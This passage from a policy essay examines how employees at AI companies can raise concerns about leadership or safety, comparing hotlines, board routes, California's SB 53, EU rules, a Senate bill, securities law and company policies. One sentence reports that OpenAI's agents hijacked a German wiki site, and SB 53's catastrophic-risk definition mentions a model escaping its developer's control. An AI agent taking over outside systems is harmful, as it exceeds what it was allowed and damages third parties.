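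Outside reviewers can also learn of concerns while checking something else. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that independent firms check whether AI companies follow their own published safety rules. It cites research suggesting that employees may tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. Because the reviewer asks, the employee does not have to start the conversation. The most thorough version it describes happens every 12 months, so a concern that arises at a random moment would wait six months on average for the next review. Employees may also censor themselves, and a company could follow its rules while its chief executive misled the board about something the rules don't cover.

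### What these routes cost

Managers worry about false reports. Stubben and Welch mention the fear that employees who expect to lose their jobs will file frivolous complaints to gain legal protection. Boudreau and colleagues assumed that nobody in their survey lied, since workers had little to gain and much stigma to fear. They checked this by comparing workers with enough schooling to become supervisors, who might benefit from a rival's fall, with those who had less, and found no consistent difference. Likely successors to a chief executive have far more to gain than a sewing machine operator, so a board should ask what any senior accuser stands to gain.

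Each additional person who reads a report could leak it. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. If a hotline copies a report to five people and each has an independent 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 23%. At an AI company, a leak could expose technical secrets as well as the reporter's identity.

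Routes that hide the reporter or the report also put the accused at a disadvantage. A person can answer a signed dissent point by point, but has no way to answer a garbled "yes" and may never learn of an accusation held in escrow. The more a route hides, the milder the action its reports should justify. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), an article by the researchers behind the garment factory survey, says a garbled report might justify training for a manager or a closer yearly review, while dismissal would need further investigation. Even those measures would fall on some innocent managers, so everyone has to know beforehand that the records contain false complaints. J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh* adds that the researchers advised the company to try to change its managers' behaviour,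 because dismissing every offender would have been very costly.

When a concern is about the chief executive, the board could first review records it already has a right to see, then question witnesses, and then hear the chief executive's explanation before any vote to dismiss. It should not skip the chief executive's explanation, as OpenAI's directors did, but it can delay hearing it while there is a real danger that someone will destroy evidence or punish a witness.

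### Which delay each route shortens

To shorten the whole delay between an employee's first doubts and action by the board, a company needs several reporting routes, because a hotline doesn't help someone who is still unsure and a survey can't compel the board to act.

| Route | Who receives the report | Who learns the reporter's name | Stage it mainly shortens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Vendor, then people the company chose | Nobody, unless the details give it away | Telling someone with power | More use went with fewer lawsuits |
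| Dissent procedure | The next manager up, and so on to the top | Everyone involved | Action | Long use at two agencies, no trial |
| Aviation-style confidential reporting | An outside body with no power to punish | That body, for a short time | Noticing, by other people | Long use, no trial |
| Speak-up guardian | A colleague with direct access to the board | The guardian | Becoming sure enough, telling someone with power | Wide use, no trial |
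| Escrow | An intermediary | The intermediary, and others after a match | Becoming sure enough, telling a peer | Theory and use by students |
| Garbled survey | A survey team | The interviewer | Telling someone with power | Randomized trial on harassment by supervisors |
| Directors' meetings without the chief executive | Fellow directors | Fellow directors | Telling a peer, action | Argued for |
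| Scheduled private talks | An independent director | That director | Telling someone with power | Argued for |
| The board's own lawyers | Lawyers, then the board | The lawyers | Becoming sure enough, action | Argued for |
| Internal audit | Auditors, then a board committee | The auditors | Noticing, becoming sure enough | Studies in other industries |
| Outside compliance review | Reviewers, then the board | The reviewers | Noticing, telling someone with power | Argued for at AI companies |

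## What the law and AI companies' own policies protect

A hotline or a private talk with a director does little for employees who expect to lose their jobs for speaking up. When AI company employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024, few laws protected them. The signers explained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, and that governments did not yet regulate many of the dangers that worried them.

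They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish critics by interfering with their vested equity.
2. Current and former staff would have a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise.
3. Staff could raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
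4. Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The fourth principle is milder than it looks, because the signers accepted that people should first use an adequate anonymous route if one existed. All four principles concern risks from AI systems, so to rely on them, a researcher who doubted the chief executive's honesty would have to show that the dishonesty made a system more dangerous.

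### California's law

In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named whistleblower protection as a key way to make AI companies more transparent. A group of experts wrote the report at the request of California's governor, Gavin Newsom. Three months later, Newsom signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53, which applies to companies that train the largest models.

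Its new protections cover only employees whose job includes "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies, but an accountant or an executive's assistant almost certainly doesn't, even though either could learn that the chief executive had misled the board. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

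A protected report must reveal either a breach of the law's safety rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

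Many serious concerns fall short of that. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The company said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Harm to children from a chatbot hardly fits the definition of a catastrophic risk, so a report about it would have to rest on some other breach of law. OpenAI also reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site before outside researchers revealed it, as Nolan notes. An employee who wanted to alert the authorities sooner would have had to argue that the incident pointed to a danger on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

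SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, to a federal authority, to someone with authority over the employee, and to another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The law does not list journalists or private safety groups. It is unclear whether a single independent director counts as a person with authority over a researcher, since directors normally exercise their authority as a board.

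A company with revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. It must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done in response. These updates make it harder for a company to dismiss a concern with a polite reply.

The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A report could therefore take up to three months to reach the directors, or about six and a half weeks on average if reports arrive at random times. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. But the law doesn't specify who runs the process, so the first person to read a report accusing the chief executive could still be a compliance officer whose pay the chief executive sets.

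SB 53 is stronger on what happens after retaliation. An employee who sues must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons without the report. A judge deciding whether to order temporary relief before the case ends must consider the chilling effect on other staff, and any such order stays in force during an appeal. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, is critical overall but credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post notices of employees' rights in the workplace.

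### When a false statement breaks the law

SB 53 also bars companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It bars large companies from making such statements about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large company.

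Employees who report such a statement don't have to show that anyone is in danger. Staff outside the safety teams can also report it, because an older section of California's Labor Code protects any employee who reports a breach of law to the government or a superior.

This rule comes closer than any other in SB 53 to requiring honest leaders, but it covers what the company tells people. If a chief executive wrongly tells the directors that a safety test is complete, that may not count as a statement by the company, because the board is part of the company. Murati's account of Altman and the safety review raises the same problem, since a false remark to a colleague would probably break no rule. Skipping the review might break one if the company's framework had promised a review, because large companies must comply with their frameworks.

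So an employee can sometimes turn a doubt about honesty into a report of a broken promise, but only if the promise is specific enough to break. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that most of the 12 frameworks they graded used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, including pausing development. They add that what would count as violating a framework remains legally unclear. The law may even encourage vague frameworks, since employees have less to report when their company promises less.

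### Europe

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, explicitly including the AI Act since August 2026. Organizations with 50 or more workers must set up an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within a further three months. Workers may instead report directly to a public authority. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the makers of the most capable models, opened its own channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

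The directive comes closer than SB 53 to the fourth principle in the 2024 letter. It protects people who go public if they have already told the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is imminent danger to the public. They can also go public at once if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or probably achieve nothing.

The directive still requires a breach, though it counts acts that defeat the purpose of the rules as well as plainly unlawful ones. A company that gives the European Commission misleading information about a model can breach the AI Act, but a chief executive who misleads only the company's directors probably doesn't. Protection also depends on where the employee works. An engineer in Dublin can ask an Irish court to undo a dismissal, while one in San Francisco would probably have to rely on American law.

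### The bill in Congress

No single federal law protects all American whistleblowers. One statute protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but private-sector protections generally apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing. Sayidali and colleagues describe state laws as similarly patchy and note that most, with the notable exception of New York's, cover only breaches of law.

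In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to people who work on AI in private companies. The bill sets no minimum number of casualties, so it could protect an engineer who reports a danger that threatens only ten people. It would also cover reports of violations of federal law and of security lapses that might let someone steal AI technology. It would protect reports inside the company as well as to the government, and bar companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration.

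The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and 22 groups wrote to its chairman in support (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. That version also covers contractors.

The whistleblower group AIWI wants three changes. It would protect people who go public when other routes have failed or would be futile, or when a danger is serious and imminent. It would let judges grant relief as soon as there is reasonable cause to believe that a company retaliated, not only after the employee wins. And it would forbid companies from using confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements to discourage reports, as a securities rule already does.

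### Securities rules

That rule, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17, forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities law violation to the SEC, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to both private and listed companies. People who give the SEC original information can receive 10–30% of the money it collects in a case with sanctions above $1 million.

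Securities law protects employees against retaliation less evenly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies, such as Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, who report suspected fraud to a superior or to the government. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers larger damages, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that it protects only people who have already reported to the SEC. Someone at a private company who first tells a director that the chief executive has misled investors, and loses their job before contacting the SEC, has no claim under Dodd-Frank. The rule gives people a reason to skip internal reporting, which most whistleblowers try first.

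What each law covers depends on whom the chief executive misled. The answers here are based on the wording of the laws, which judges may interpret differently.

| | Directors wrongly told that a safety review is complete | False public statement that the company did a review its framework requires | Investors wrongly told that a model passed its safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only if a catastrophic danger results | Yes | Yes, if the tests concern catastrophic risk |
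| EU directive and AI Act | Probably not | If it breaches a duty under the AI Act | Probably not |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Only if a specific danger results | Only if a specific danger results or it breaks federal law | Probably, as a breach of federal law |
| Securities rules | Probably not | If it misleads investors | Yes |

Only the first column shows a pure concern about candour, and none of the laws covers it unless a danger follows. For example, they don't cover a report that a chief executive told two executives different things about their jobs, as Sutskever said Altman had done. Legislators have a reason for this limit, since courts are badly placed to decide whether a leader is trustworthy. But a researcher who reported the "consistent pattern of lying" that Sutskever alleged would get no protection today unless part of that pattern also broke the law or endangered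 the public.

### Telling an outside safety group

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had been in contact with private safety organizations. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy institute LawAI, wrote that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. Nolan quotes Bullock as saying that no law he knew of protected disclosures to outside safety groups, and that the law "probably shouldn't". Bullock did not take a position on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the three.

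Bullock's reading fits the text of SB 53, and there are good arguments for leaving the law that way. A private group cannot make a company do anything and has no public duty to investigate. Its computers may be easier to hack than a government's, so secrets it holds could reach rivals or foreign states. Anyone can found a safety organization, and an employee could choose whichever one already agreed with them. A company would also struggle to tell a warning from a leak.

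On the other hand, few officials could judge quickly from the records of a model's behaviour whether something had gone wrong, while METR's staff do this as their job. The OceanGate safety complaint sat with a government agency for months. People not yet sure of their concern are also unlikely to take it to an attorney general, but they might ask an expert whether it makes sense. Companies already accept that outsiders may need internal access. Nolan reports that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it would let evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices.

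In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, who signed the 2024 letter, distinguishes trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. A law could protect disclosure of the second kind but not the first. This would not settle every case, because a record of an AI agent's misbehaviour can reveal how the company's systems work.

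A legislature could also name the groups that may receive such reports. Britain has a similar list of bodies to which workers can safely report. Most are public regulators, but the list includes a charity, the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children. Groups could qualify for an AI list by meeting security standards and promising not to publish what they receive. That would answer most of the objections, and a company would know in advance which conversations it could not punish workers for. It would help less with concerns about leadership, because METR's expertise is in AI systems, not in judging whether a chief executive has been honest with the board.

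The House Democrats who wrote to Altman in October also asked about dismissals of staff who had talked to safety groups or oversight bodies, according to Constantin. They requested a promise not to fire whistleblowers, which would help staff only if OpenAI said which outsiders they could talk to under its protection.

### What the companies promise

Under SB 53, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI should all now have, at minimum, an anonymous internal channel for safety staff to report concerns, with monthly updates. Beyond that, their published commitments differ in who receives a report and what it may cover.

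OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy bans retaliation, provides an anonymous hotline, and states that staff agreements do not stop employees from going to government agencies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

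In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, Anthropic let staff anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer and promised to protect them from retaliation. Reports about the officer's own conduct could go to a member of the board. Anthropic also promised that any non-disparagement clause would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause existed. The route to the board was useful because the officer at the time, Jared Kaplan, was one of the company's founders. But the reporting process covered only breaches of this policy, and only complaints about the officer were sure to bypass him. Staff who doubted what the chief executive had told the directors would have needed another route.

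Google and Meta rely mainly on general codes of conduct that ban retaliation and direct staff to managers, compliance teams and helplines. As listed companies, they must also let employees send complaints about accounting anonymously to a committee of independent directors. An engineer at either company therefore has a clearer path to the board for concerns about accounting than for concerns about a safety review. xAI's published risk framework of August 2025 briefly mentioned whistleblower protection for employees who alert government agencies to imminent threats to public safety.

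Outsiders could better tell whether staff trust any of these routes if companies published how many reports they received, how many concerned senior leaders, how long they took to answer them and how many of the people who reported still worked there a year later. The five companies do not regularly publish these figures. Starting in January 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymized totals of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed, but these will not include reports that stayed inside a company.

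Outside graders have mostly had to assess documents. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The governance criteria cover risk culture, audits, board oversight and transparency, among other things. The median score on these was 20%, but a company that adopted its peers' best practice on each one would have scored 75%.

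| Measure of governance | Result across 12 companies |
|---|---|
| Median governance score | 20% |
| Score if one company adopted every peer's best practice | 75% |
| Median score for an executive in charge of risk | 0% |
| Companies scoring 0% on internal audit | 7 |

That gap is larger than for any other part of the frameworks, which suggests that companies could improve their governance without inventing anything new. The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so a company with a good speak-up culture and a short framework would score badly, and one with a poor culture could still score well. Anthropic was also the only company to describe an executive risk officer in detail, but the description does not show whether staff would dare to tell that officer about a colleague.

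### Whether rewards work

In a study of corporate fraud, Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. In healthcare, the government is often the customer, and the False Claims Act lets people who expose fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep part of any money recovered. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

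Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that larger financial incentives led whistleblowers to file more lawsuits under the same act. The government also investigated these cases for longer, joined more of them and settled a higher share, which suggests that money did not mainly attract weak claims. Few of the federal employees surveyed in 2010 said that a cash award would matter to them, but people may prefer not to admit that it would.

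Whistleblower rewards are hard to apply to doubts about a leader because they are paid out of fines. If California paid a whistleblower 30% of the largest penalty for one violation of SB 53, the reward would be $300,000. The engineer in the earlier example, who has $4 million of vested shares, would lose $400,000 if the report cut the company's value by a tenth. If a leader's dishonesty broke no law, there would be no fine and so no reward.

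### Whether retaliation claims succeed

The legal scholar Richard Moberly examined the first three years of retaliation claims under Sarbanes-Oxley. Employees won 3.6% of the cases that government investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went on to an administrative judge. These figures exclude settlements, some of which may have been generous, and some of the losing claims were surely weak. But the act's burden of proof, which is almost the same as SB 53's, favours employees on paper, and they still won few cases. Moberly found that officials often read the act narrowly and rejected claims on legal grounds before considering whether the company had retaliated. In 2024 the Supreme Court made these cases easier to win by ruling that employees need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

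The earlier example of the engineer shows why the success rate matters. For an engineer who fully believed that OpenAI punished people for speaking, the cost was 24, of which 20 was the expected loss from dismissal, against a gain of 20. Suppose now that a dismissed employee can sue, and that a successful claim makes good the whole loss. If s is the chance of success, the cost of speaking is

4 + 20 × (1 − s)

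| Chance that a claim succeeds | Cost of speaking | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | Stays silent even when certain |
| 6.5% | 22.7 | Stays silent even when certain |
| 20% | 20 | 1 |
| 50% | 14 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 8 | 0.4 |

A legal claim that succeeds one time in fifteen barely changes the engineer's decision. Even an engineer who is completely certain would speak up only if claims succeeded more than one time in five. The example overstates the law's protection, because a claim can take years and a researcher who wins back pay has still lost those years of access to the models. Early relief, which SB 53 allows and the Senate bill lacks, may therefore matter more to an AI researcher than the size of the final award.
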